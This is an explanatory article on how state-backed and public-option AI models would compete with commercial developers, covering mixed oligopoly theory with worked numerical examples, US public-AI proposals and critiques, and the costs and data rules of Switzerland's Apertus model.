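# State-backed and public-option AI models in competition with commercial developers

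## What mixed oligopoly theory says about a public AI model

A state-backed AI model is one whose development is funded in substantial part by a government, whoever owns or runs it. Switzerland, India and South Korea each have at least one. Some writers in the United States want a public option, a publicly provided service that people could choose while private ones remain available. Such models enter a market led by a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

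Economists call a market a mixed oligopoly when it has few sellers and at least one pursues public welfare while the others pursue profit. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, traces the theory to a 1966 article by Merrill and Schneider, who saw the public firm as a midpoint between complete government ownership of an industry and regulation from outside. A government that dislikes the prices in an industry can regulate it, or it can open a firm there and sell for less. Most of the theory developed around industries such as electricity, airlines, banking and the post. In AI, it bears on the dispute over whether public money would restrain the commercial developers, displace private supply and investment, or only add another competitor to the race for capability.

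### What a model costs and how many governments back one

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system on which other firms build products for many tasks. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a developer supplies the model and a second firm, the deployer, adapts it and sells the result to users. The developer pays a fixed cost for training, the computation that sets the model's internal parameters, no matter how many people use the model. It also pays to run the model each time it produces an answer.

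A government that budgets only for a model's final training run will probably leave out most of the cost. By the estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, showed the same pattern, with annual research computing spending of $141 million and $216 million. A follower should need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for others, but Denain and Wu had only three companies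 to compare and found the evidence for this inconclusive.

Running AI models costs about the same order of magnitude as training them. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than both 2025 figures combined. A typical one-gigawatt data center now costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

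By contrast, public efforts are numerous but mostly modest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index called *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which tracks government-backed computing, data or models meant to reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Most of the projects are data centers and computing schemes, while models make up 32 percent of the index.

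CNAS estimates that about 40 percent of the model projects train from scratch, the highest share yet. The index lists 21 such projects among roughly 63, which is closer to a third, but the higher figure may leave out projects that do not disclose what they built on. Most of the others that disclose a starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama is the most common choice. CNAS judges all the from-scratch models to be far behind the frontier. About two thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

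Ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of the public investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds. CNAS notes that outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Individual projects range from $3.54 billion for a government cloud in Abu Dhabi to $97 million for a Spanish health-computing center and about $4 million for a shared facility at the University of Cape Town. Some of these sums have been announced but not yet spent.

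Five American companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. At that rate, the five together would spend $300 million, a typical upper figure for a country outside the top ten, in just over three hours.

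The comparison is somewhat unfair to the governments, because the companies' data centers will serve many kinds of customers for years. A small private developer is a fairer comparison for a national model, and a mid-sized national budget could cover what MiniMax or Z.ai spends on research computing each year. Almost no government can afford a public frontier developer, but cost does not rule out a public follower. Most of the theory below concerns how a follower with higher costs affects a market.

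### Three effects of public entry

A discipline effect occurs when private firms cut prices, or improve quality or safety, because a public alternative exists. A price cut alone is weak evidence of this, since computing gets cheaper and private rivals undercut one another anyway. Stronger evidence would be a cut that follows the public model's launch and appears only in the languages or sectors it serves, or a buyer who wins better terms by threatening to switch to it. The public model can have this effect without selling much. Matsumura, Matsushima and Ishibashi (2007), in *Privatization and entries of foreign enterprises in a differentiated industry*, note that Brazil's government used a public medical institution as a potential competitor when it bargained with the drug company Roche. A tiny market share therefore does not refute a claim of discipline, but whoever makes the claim must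 show what private firms conceded.

Crowding out means that public supply or funding displaces private output or investment that would otherwise have happened. The sign of displaced output is that the public model's users previously paid for a private one, while total use hardly grows. Displaced investment is harder to see because it never happened. A startup may find no backers after a ministry announces its own model, a company may cancel a training run, or engineers and chips may go to the public project instead. Subsidizing work that a firm would have done anyway also counts as crowding out.

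Both effects depend on people treating the public and private models as substitutes. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a framework for governments deciding whether to buy or build a model, national models typically coexist with commercial ones and serve specific or public-interest needs. Where that holds, a public model takes little business from private firms and puts little pressure on them to lower prices.

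An extra-racer effect occurs when a public project speeds up the race for capability without restraining the firms already in it. Evidence for it would be that a frontier developer or another government brought forward a training run or raised its spending in response to the project, or that a leading firm adopted a technique the project had published. There would also be no sign of lower prices or more careful practice. A well-funded model near the frontier might have this effect, but a small model that repeats known methods is unlikely to.

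### A worked example with domestic rivals

A numerical example shows how discipline and crowding out of output fit together. Suppose buyers take Q units of an AI service when the price is P = 100 − Q. Two private firms sell the service, and each unit costs them 10. Each firm chooses how much to supply, taking the other's quantity as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition.

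When a private firm selling q units adds one more, it receives P for that unit but lowers the price by 1 on all the units it already sells. It therefore expands until P − q equals its unit cost of 10, so q = P − 10. With two such firms, the price is 40 and each sells 30 units. The buyers' surplus, which is what the service is worth to them minus what they pay, is 60²/2 = 1,800. The firms make a profit of 30 on each of 60 units, which is also 1,800, so welfare, the sum of the two, is 3,600.

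Now a public firm enters with unit cost c, aiming to maximise welfare. An extra unit is worth P to the person who buys it and costs c to produce. The small fall in price that it causes only moves money from sellers to buyers, so for total welfare it cancels out. The public firm thus expands until P = c. Each private firm still follows its own rule and sells c − 10. Buyers take 100 − c units in all, which leaves 120 − 3c for the public firm, and welfare is

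W = (100 − c)²/2 + 2(c − 10)².

If the public firm is as efficient as its rivals, at c = 10, the price falls to 10 and private firms produce nothing. Poyago-Theotoky gives this as the general result for equal and constant unit costs, and calls it rather unsatisfactory as a description of markets where both kinds of firm survive. Yet welfare is at its highest, 4,050. Crowding out is harmless by this measure because the public firm replaces private output at the same cost.

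To drive out the private firms, the public firm must also be able to serve the whole market. Yi and Wei (2024) instead limit the capacity of the welfare-maximising supplier in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*. If the public firm in the example has c = 10 but can supply only 30 units, the private firms sell 20 each, the price is 30 and welfare is 3,850. A public model with a fixed allotment of chips looks more like this limited-capacity case.

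The result changes when the public producer has a higher cost per unit than its private rivals. If c = 25, the price falls from 40 to 25, a large discipline effect, but private sales halve from 60 to 30, and the public firm supplies 45. Fifteen of those 45 units are new to the market. Buyers value them at between 25 and 40 each, and they cost 25 each to produce, for a gain of 112.5. The other 30 also cost 25 each but replace units that private firms made for 10, a waste of 450. Welfare falls by 337.5, to 3,262.5.

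For any c up to 40, the gain is (40 − c)²/2 and the waste is 2(40 − c)(c − 10). The gain is larger only when c is below 16. Between 16 and 40, public entry lowers welfare, most of all at c = 28. At 40 the public firm sells nothing, so entry changes nothing. Buyers are better off at any c below 40, but between 16 and 40 they gain less than the private firms lose, because higher production costs absorb part of the lost profit.

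A public firm that tries to maximise welfare can reduce it because, like the private firms, it takes its rivals' quantities as given when it chooses its own. In fact, each unit it adds displaces two thirds of a unit of private output. A public firm that could fix its quantity first, knowing how the others would respond, would account for that loss, and in this example it would stay out of the market if its cost were 20 or more. However, a ministry may not be able to commit itself to a small model.

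### Foreign rivals

Most governments that back a model compete with American or Chinese firms, whose profits go abroad. In *A Mixed Oligopoly in the Presence of Foreign Private Firms*, Fjell and Pal (1996) added foreign firms to the theory and found that the price is lower than when all private rivals are domestic.

Suppose instead that foreigners own both private firms in the example, and that the government counts only domestic buyers' surplus and the public firm's profit or loss. Domestic welfare before entry is then 1,800, because the other 1,800 leaves the country. After entry, a lower price on units bought from the foreign firms is a net gain for the country, because the government does not count those firms' lost revenue. The public firm therefore expands output past the point where price equals its cost c, until the price is below c by an amount equal to the number of units the foreign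 firms sell. The resulting price is P = (c + 20)/3.

At c = 25, the price drops to 15. The foreign firms sell 5 units each, and the public firm sells 75, losing 10 on each. Buyers' surplus is 3,612.5, the public loss is 750, and domestic welfare rises from 1,800 to 2,862.5. The table compares the two cases.

| Public unit cost | Price, domestic rivals | Public / private sales | Total welfare | Price, foreign rivals | Public / private sales | Domestic welfare |
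|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public firm | 40 | 0 / 60 | 3,600 | 40 | 0 / 60 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 / 0 | 4,050 | 10 | 90 / 0 | 4,050 |
| 16 | 16 | 72 / 12 | 3,600 | 12 | 84 / 4 | 3,536 |
| 25 | 25 | 45 / 30 | 3,262.5 | 15 | 75 / 10 | 2,862.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 / 60 | 3,600 | 20 | 60 / 20 | 2,000 |

The sign flips mainly because of what the government counts, and only a little because of what the public firm does differently. If the public firm had priced at its cost of 25, as before, buyers' surplus would have risen from 1,800 to 2,812.5 and private profits would have fallen from 1,800 to 450. That is a loss of 337.5 if the government counts both, but a gain of 1,012.5 if it ignores the profits. Selling below cost adds only another 50 to that gain.

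Ghosh, Mitra and Saha (2015), in *Privatization, Underpricing, and Welfare in the Presence of Foreign Competition*, explain the below-cost price as a response to leakage. The public firm treats spending on foreign goods as money lost to the country, so it produces more to reduce that spending. They call this reasoning mercantile. In the example, it can justify a very inefficient producer, because domestic welfare rises as long as the public firm's cost is below about 44.6. That is more than four times its rivals' cost and higher than the price buyers paid before it entered the market.

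Much of this comes at the expense of foreigners, whose profits fall from 1,800 to 50 at c = 25. The two countries' combined welfare falls from 3,600 to 2,912.5. This arithmetic therefore supports a national model only as a way to move income across a border, with some waste. The argument would be much weaker if the supplier's home country retaliated or if domestic pension funds held the supplier's shares.

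None of these figures includes the fixed cost of training, F. A domestic public model with no cost gap raises welfare by 450 before training, so it is worth building only if F is below 450. With foreign rivals and c = 25, the limit is 1,062.5. A public firm that prices at its unit cost earns nothing towards F, so the taxpayer covers all of it.

When training is costly, a public firm can also crowd out private investment. With domestic rivals and c = 25, its entry cuts each private firm's earnings from 900 to 225. If training the next generation of models costs each private firm 300, both would have invested before the public firm entered, but neither will now. The public firm then serves the whole market at a price of 25. Welfare after training costs falls from 3,000 to 2,812.5 less whatever the public firm spends on its own training, and no private developer is left to improve on its model.

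Matsumura and colleagues analyse this more fully for firms that set prices, sell differentiated products and enter or leave freely. When the number of firms is fixed, a public firm as efficient as its rivals makes every firm charge less, and the benefit is greatest when its rivals are foreign. When firms can enter and leave, fewer private firms operate, and those that remain charge the same prices as they would without the public firm. Consumers get a cheap public product but less variety. If these rivals are all foreign, the public firm prices at marginal cost and cannot recover its fixed cost, and the country would always do better to privatise it.

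How much weight this deserves depends on the firms involved. Free entry is a poor description of the frontier, where a single large data center costs $38 billion. It better describes the market for smaller national developers, which a state-backed model in the local language would compete with first.

### When a public firm does better by seeking profit

In the example with domestic rivals, the public firm's aim of maximising welfare was part of the problem because it led the firm to expand too far. De Fraja and Delbono (1989) generalised this result in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, which compares four regimes: a public firm that maximises welfare and moves before its rivals, one that maximises welfare and moves at the same time, one that seeks profit like its rivals, and a wholly nationalised industry. When there are enough private firms, a public firm that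 moves at the same time as they do achieves more welfare by seeking profit. De Fraja and Delbono had called this "rather paradoxical" in their 1986 working paper.

In their model, public and private firms all have the same costs, a fixed amount plus kq²/2 for output q, so each further unit costs more to make than the one before. The welfare-maximising public firm produces until its last unit costs as much as the price. The private firms stop well short of that point to keep the price up. The public firm therefore makes its last units at a higher cost than its rivals would have.

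With demand again at P = 100 − Q and k = 1, the paradox does not arise with two private rivals. Welfare before fixed costs is 3,611 if the public firm pursues welfare and 3,600 if it pursues profit. With three rivals, welfare is higher if the public firm pursues profit, at 3,889 rather than 3,878. When it pursues welfare, its last unit costs 28.6 and each rival's costs only 14.3. If it switches to profit, the price rises from 28.6 to 33.3 and buyers lose, but production spreads evenly over the four firms, and the saving in cost slightly exceeds the value of the lost output. A public firm is less needed to hold the price down when there are more private firms.

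The differences here are small and depend on timing. Poyago-Theotoky points out that a public firm that can commit to its output first always does better under public ownership than it would if privatised.

A cost gap strengthens the argument. In the earlier example with two domestic rivals and c = 25, a profit-seeking public firm would sell only 11.25 units at a price of 36.25, and welfare would be 3,537, compared with 3,262.5 under a welfare-seeking firm. Seeking profit is better than seeking welfare for any c between about 14.7 and 40, though at c = 25 having no public firm is better still. With foreign rivals and the same c, seeking welfare is better. Domestic welfare is 2,862.5 when the public firm seeks welfare and sells at a loss, but only 2,159 when it seeks profit.

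Later work considers partial privatisation. In Matsumura's 1998 model, which Poyago-Theotoky also surveys, the state sells part of the firm, which then maximises a weighted mix of welfare and profit. In this model, full privatisation is never the best choice, and full nationalisation is best only if the public firm has no competitors. The best share to sell rises with the number of private rivals and falls as foreigners own more of them. A government can get much the same result without selling any shares by tying managers' pay partly to profit.

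Mixed oligopoly theory implies that a state-backed model can serve its public purpose better by charging users a commercial price when its rivals are domestic and more efficient. If the rivals are foreign, the theory favours a cheap or loss-making service, at least until firms start to enter and leave the market.

### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

Buyers in the example cannot tell a public unit from a private one, but real public models are less useful than the best commercial model, often by a wide margin. A lawyer who needs the best model will not switch to a weaker one just to save money, so the price falls less and private firms lose fewer sales than the example implies. Quality also affects which buyers use the public service. Having to queue makes even a free service less attractive, and in *Luck Out or Outpay?* (2025) the users who value a service most pay the private sellers,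 while the rest take their chances with the rationed public one.

The assumption that firms compete on quantity is also doubtful, because AI developers post prices. If the two private firms in the example had sold identical services and set prices instead of quantities, they would have undercut each other until the price fell to 10, leaving a public firm nothing to correct. However, developers commit to computing capacity long before they sell the output, and firms that choose capacity first and prices later can end up close to the quantity-setting result. Still, assuming quantity competition probably overstates the benefit of a public firm. Poyago-Theotoky reports work by Ghosh and Mitra in which a public firm cuts prices more aggressively when firms choose quantities than when they choose prices.

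In Xu and colleagues' economic model, developers set both their fee and their openness, meaning how much they disclose that helps deployers adapt the AI model. A developer may begin with a low fee so that deployers gain experience with its model and find it hard to leave. A public subsidy for using the model can make this strategy less worthwhile. In that case, the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open, so the deployer pays more than before even after the subsidy. This is a risk for governments that subsidise the use of commercial models. A government's own model would give deployers an alternative, but those who switched would still lose what they had learned about the old one.

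The example's largest omission is research. Its products never improve and nobody is trying to reach the next capability first, whereas frontier developers use most of their research computing for that. Theorists have modelled research races with a public contestant, and private firms respond by spending less or more, depending on the model's assumptions. The example's measure of welfare also leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell the service, such as harm from a system that a company released too early. The effect of adding another racer could therefore be large without changing any of the numbers above.

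## United States: proposals for a public option

In the United States, public-option AI models exist mainly as proposals. Proponents hope a publicly run model would make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behave better, but they disagree about what the government should build and say little about what users would pay.

### From a federal model to nationalised laboratories

*On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a June 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, called for a federal program to develop language models that anyone could build on. Experts in federal agencies would guide the work, and elected politicians would oversee it. Small businesses and nonprofits would build their own applications on the models. Schneier and Sanders estimated that the computing for one training run would cost more than $100 million. They thought a government could afford this, especially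 as it would not need to own chip factories or data centers. They rejected a cheaper alternative, in which the federal government would license models from large companies, because the public would still be unable to see in detail how the companies trained them.

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, a short essay of March 2024, Schneier added that a federal model would offer a "baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices" that companies would have to match or exceed. He did not specify a price. He expected that demand might exceed the available computing power, and he wanted the public to have a say in who got access.

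In September 2024, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, published a larger construction plan, Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI*. It proposed government data centers, a public cloud for training and running models, organised public datasets and many more federal AI specialists. It also proposed regulating private AI firms like utilities. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers might have to separate from one another, and each would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

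Sitaraman and Pascal do not set a price for users, and they allow that the public system might serve only the government. Even then, they expect contractors to charge less and deliver on time, because an agency with its own AI staff could do the work itself. They also want the government to be able to build frontier models for safety research, so that accountable officials in a closed facility are the first to encounter any dangerous capability. They start from the premise that the United States must stay ahead of China. A government laboratory with that mission could easily intensify the race by adding another competitor, since it would need to keep up with the companies and would give China a reason to speed up.

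Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, called for a publicly controlled frontier model on 31 May 2026, according to New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog summary of his essay. He would also subsidise computing for universities and public agencies, guarantee a market for AI products that solve public problems, and pay for new public datasets. The summary doesn't specify who would operate the model or what it would cost. Klein is mainly concerned with useful work that companies neglect. He cites the Protein Data Bank, a publicly funded archive that made AI predictions of protein structure possible, though an archive costs far less than a frontier model.

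Schneier and Nathan Sanders went further in August 2026, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over both companies if they fail in the financial markets, and split each in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. Local or regional utilities would run the models and charge users regulated fees high enough to allow investment in infrastructure.

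They argue that failure is likely because a frontier model loses its value within months, the best models perform much alike, and open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only slightly behind. If that is right, taxpayers would inherit an expensive business with little pricing power. Schneier and Sanders answer that public laboratories could cooperate instead of duplicating each other's training runs, and could stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The plan would therefore take two companies out of the race, though Google, xAI and the Chinese developers would remain.

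Nationalisation also fits the idea of a public option only loosely. Under the August plan, some private models would remain on sale, but OpenAI and Anthropic customers would lose their chosen private supplier. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for nationalisation that October on the separate ground that the technology is too dangerous for private owners.

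### What federal programmes provide

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the federal programme closest to these proposals. It gives researchers and educators access to computing, data and training but does not offer the public a model. When Sitaraman and Pascal described it in 2024, it was a small pilot that relied on AI companies to contribute much of the computing. The 2023 bill to establish a permanent NAIRR did not specify whether the government would own the computers. In *The Antibiotic Warning*, the anonymous newsletter rokosbas reported that universities were still competing for donated computing time through the programme in June 2026.

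A task force created by Congress recommended $2.6 billion for research computing and data in January 2023. Schneier and Sanders objected that this money would largely serve the big technology companies and would not address public ownership. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) may well help academic research, but it can put little pressure on AI companies because it depends on their donations.

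Two other programmes had similar limits in 2024. The Department of Energy sought $455 million to apply its supercomputers, data and staff to AI for science and security, and Sitaraman and Pascal expected the programme to rely partly on private infrastructure. A contractor developed the Defense Department's shared platform for building military AI models and ran it on a private cloud.

A prominent plan in Congress in 2026 was Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public take a 50 percent stake in companies such as OpenAI, with the shares going into a public wealth fund (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*). The plan would spread the companies' gains but would not fund a public model. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, replied that taxes are a better way to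 share the money and that a public model, built by either the federal government or a state, is a better way to influence the companies. A government that owned half of OpenAI would also lose money whenever a public model took OpenAI's customers.

### Whether the government could build one

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argues that agencies would have to bid against the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers. He adds that legislators would fight over where to put the data centers, and that each new administration could change which news sources the model relied on.

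Both sides cite the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website. Nighohossian takes it as evidence that the government is bad at building complicated products. Sitaraman and Pascal blame the government's reliance on contractors and conclude that it needs more engineers of its own.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a running commentary on the Vanderbilt paper, Glenn Lockwood (2024) doubts that the government could hire the AI specialists it would need. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and was once a contractor in government supercomputing. He says AI specialists want a clear mission, a workplace that supports strong performers, and pay that in some cases would have to exceed the president's. He also asks what would happen to a public data center when Congress fails to pass a budget, since idle chips lose money every day.

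Lockwood would prefer that the government work through partnerships. The Department of Energy already pays contractors to run laboratories such as Oak Ridge, and Lockwood's employer kept paying him when a budget lapsed during his time in government. This arrangement addresses part of the staffing problem. The August 2026 plan also cites the national laboratories, but it ties researchers to civil-service pay, which gives up one advantage of having contractors run them.

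Sitaraman and Pascal reply to doubts about government competence by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Lockwood answers that the government innovates well where no company sees a profit, as with the moon landing, but that AI is already profitable for firms that add it to existing products. Warp Speed fits neither argument well, because companies had a commercial interest in vaccines, but the government mostly paid them to develop and supply the doses instead of making its own. It is a better precedent for Klein's guaranteed markets than for his public model.

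The critics agree less about crowding out. Sitaraman and Pascal say that public AI would not displace private investment, and Lockwood sees "zero threat" of it because he expects the government to compete badly. But a model that weak would not make private firms cut their prices. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to make AI cheaper, which depends on private firms risking the loss of at least some sales. Nighohossian's argument about chips and engineers suggests that public AI could crowd out private investment even if nobody used the finished model.

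Sitaraman and Pascal propose strict privacy rules and independent oversight to guard against political control. These would help, but the government running the model could later weaken them. Publishing the model and its training data would provide a stronger check, since outsiders could test each new version for changes in bias.

### Whether companies would have to match it

If the government did build a model, quality would be the least convincing of the three parts of Schneier's baseline. Schneier and Sanders conceded in 2023 that a public model might be worse than private ones and improve more slowly, but argued that wider access would make up for this. That is a reasonable case for a public service, but companies with better models would have nothing to match, except in uses they neglect.

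The effect of a public model would also depend on when it was released. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says developers earn back a significant fraction of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A public model released a year after its commercial rivals would compete mainly with products whose prices had already fallen. It would therefore do little to restrain the prices of the newest models, and would take little of the income that pays for the next ones.

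The ethical baseline depends on whether customers would switch products because of a company's practices. Buyers can see prices, but few know whether a developer licensed its training data, and many who do may still choose the more useful product. A public model could have more influence on lawmakers, and so put pressure on companies through regulation. If it worked well using only licensed data, companies would find it harder to tell Congress that a licensing rule was impossible to meet.

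A public option could most plausibly restrain prices in the government's own purchases. A department that can run a model good enough for the job, even if it is not the best, can refuse a bad offer, much as Brazil used a public laboratory in bargaining with Roche. Lockwood objects that suppliers of advanced computing run late because the work is new and difficult, and a threat to switch would not change that. The threat could still lower the price of routine work such as summarising documents, where many models are good enough.

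### How a free service can raise private prices

A free AI model for the general public can raise prices instead of lowering them if it runs short of capacity. Teddy Mekonnen's *Luck Out or Outpay?* examines a free public service that competes with one private seller of the same good. Mekonnen had housing, education and healthcare in mind, so applying his results to AI is an extrapolation.

In his opening example, a quarter of buyers value the good at 1, half value it at 4, and a quarter value it at 11. Each wants one unit, and the seller has no production costs. With no public service, the seller earns the most by charging 4. Three quarters of buyers pay, for a profit of 3 with the total number of buyers normalized to 1. The middle group pays what the good is worth to it, so only the high-value group gains, by 7 each, and consumer surplus is 7/4.

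Now the government opens a free service that can supply a quarter of all buyers, just enough for the low-value group. If only that group used it, consumer surplus would rise to 2. But buyers in the middle group gain nothing from buying at a price of 4, so they prefer a chance of getting the good for free. The service attracts more people than it can supply, so it holds a lottery.

The seller could cut its price to win the middle group back. However, each buyer it wins back leaves the lottery, which improves the odds for everyone remaining and makes the free service more attractive. To win back the whole group, the seller would have to charge nothing. It earns the most, a profit of 1, by charging 2 and winning back half of the group.

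The seller earns more by giving up the middle group. Three quarters of all buyers then compete for enough units to supply one quarter, so each has a one-in-three chance of getting one. That chance is worth 11/3 to a high-value buyer, who will therefore pay up to 11 − 11/3 = 22/3 for a guaranteed unit. The seller charges 22/3 and earns 11/6.

A crowded free service thus lets the seller charge more to customers who want to avoid the crowd. The seller still earns less than the 3 it earned before the service opened, but it loses less this way than by competing on price. Consumer surplus falls from 7/4 to 5/3, because the high-value group loses 5/6 while the low-value and middle groups together gain 3/4. A government that cared mostly about people who could not afford the private product might accept this outcome.

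The result depends heavily on the size of the service. The table shows Mekonnen's case, in which the service has capacity for a quarter of buyers, and the results for other capacities under the same assumptions.

| Share of buyers the free service can supply | Chance of getting it | Private price | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 1/20 | 1 in 15 | 10.27 | 2.57 | 0.33 |
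| 1/4 | 1 in 3 | 7.33 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| 1/2 | 2 in 3 | 3.67 | 0.92 | 3.33 |

A small service does the most harm here because it makes the middle group expensive for the seller to keep but is too small to give the high-value group a real alternative. If the service could supply less than about 3 percent of buyers, the seller would keep the middle group and cut the price slightly. Once the seller has given up that group, adding capacity always lowers the price, which falls back below 4 when the service can supply nearly half of all buyers.

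In Mekonnen's general model, buyers' values vary continuously and the seller chooses a cutoff value θ. Buyers above the cutoff pay, and those below it enter the lottery. If F(θ) is the share of buyers below the cutoff and k is the share that the service can supply, the price is

p = θ(1 − k/F(θ)),

which is the cutoff buyer's value multiplied by the chance of missing out. Extra capacity reduces the chance of missing out, but it also leads the seller to raise the cutoff. The price falls if the first change outweighs the second. Mekonnen shows that this happens when paying customers drop away quickly enough as the cutoff rises, when the revenue lost with each further group rises quickly enough, or through some combination of the two. People who rely on the free service gain from extra capacity in every case.

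If buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the price is (1 − k)/2, where k is the share of buyers the free service can supply, so any free service lowers the price. If 95 percent of buyers instead have values in the upper half of that range, consumer surplus falls until the service can supply about 1.2 percent of buyers. Total welfare falls until it can supply about 24 percent, even before counting the cost of the service.

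Each private seller has less incentive to crowd the free service when there are more of them. A seller that turns buyers away loses their business, but the resulting congestion lets all its rivals charge more too. With N sellers and evenly spread buyer values, the price is (1 − k)/(N + 1), where k is the share of buyers the free service can supply. If that share is a fifth, a single seller charges 0.40 and applicants to the free service have a one-in-three chance of getting a place. With three sellers, the price falls to 0.20 and the chance rises to one in two. As the number of sellers grows, the price approaches zero, which is the sellers' cost in this model, and the free service no longer has more applicants than places.

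### A government chatbot and downloadable weights

A free government chatbot short of computing power would probably limit messages or make people wait instead of holding a lottery. A law firm that needed answers all day would pay a private developer to avoid the delays. Several developers compete for that business, and some also offer free services, so they would have less room to raise prices than Mekonnen's single seller. The danger of higher prices is greater in a specialised market where one company has few rivals.

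Many people could also try the free chatbot first and pay only when it was full, an arrangement Mekonnen also considers. Since everyone would already have tried the free service, the seller could no longer make it more crowded, and in his example the seller would keep charging 4. Consumer surplus would be about 2.56, but the low-value group's chance of free service would fall from one in three to one in four, because the high-value group would now compete for it. This version fits services that charge per question. Monthly subscriptions are closer to the original version, since people who have already paid have little reason to wait for the free service.

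An open-weight public model would avoid much of the problem, because hosting companies could sell access to it and add machines as demand grew. Mekonnen compares his results with a market in which many small competitors supply an alternative at a constant cost. The dominant seller cannot make that alternative worse by turning buyers away, so the alternative limits what the seller can charge. The seller could charge more when chips are scarce, because a rush of users to the public model would push up the price of hosting it.

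The ceiling depends on the quality gap, meaning how far the public model's usefulness falls below that of the best commercial one. Suppose that in the three-group example a hosted public model costs 1 to use and is worth 60 percent as much to each buyer as the private model. A middle-group buyer would gain 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 from it, so would pay at most 2.6 for the private model. The seller does best by cutting its price from 4 to 2.6, which keeps all its customers, so the public model lowers the price without gaining any users. If the public model were worth only 25 percent as much, the middle group would gain nothing from it and the price would stay at 4.

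## Switzerland: Apertus, a free and fully open public model

Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, that anyone can download. The country's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both are free, even for commercial use. Apertus is also fully open, meaning that its developers released the trained parameters, or weights, published the training code, and documented the data well enough for outsiders to inspect it.

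Because Apertus is free, its effect on commercial prices depends on how useful it is and who pays for the computers that run it.

### What it cost to build

The developers trained Apertus on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that the main training run of the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), excluding failures, downtime and early problems with speed. They think a repeat would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, and use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

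Most of the support for Apertus was computer time provided by public bodies. According to *Apertus*, EPFL's release announcement, CSCS committed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and to models for particular fields. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, added funding, and so did Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecommunications company. The announcement gives no total in francs, but a critic quoted by SwissCommunity, a website for Swiss people abroad, put the cost at ten million.

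That figure is plausible for the computing alone. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training run would have cost between $12 million and $18 million, roughly a tenth of what the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. Salaries, experiments and later versions would add to that cost.

The larger sacrifice may be the research that Alps could have supported instead. A run of 8.8 million GPU-hours uses about 9 percent of the machine's annual capacity and occupies more than a third of its chips while it lasts. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledges debate about how Switzerland shares out this computing. Because Alps is a research machine, any projects displaced would mainly be academic ones.

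### Data rules and licence

The developers used only openly available data. Many websites have a robots.txt file that tells automated crawlers what they may copy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web as well, so if a publisher objected in 2024, they also removed its pages from 2018. They filtered out personal information and toxic text, and kept computer code only if its licence was permissive.

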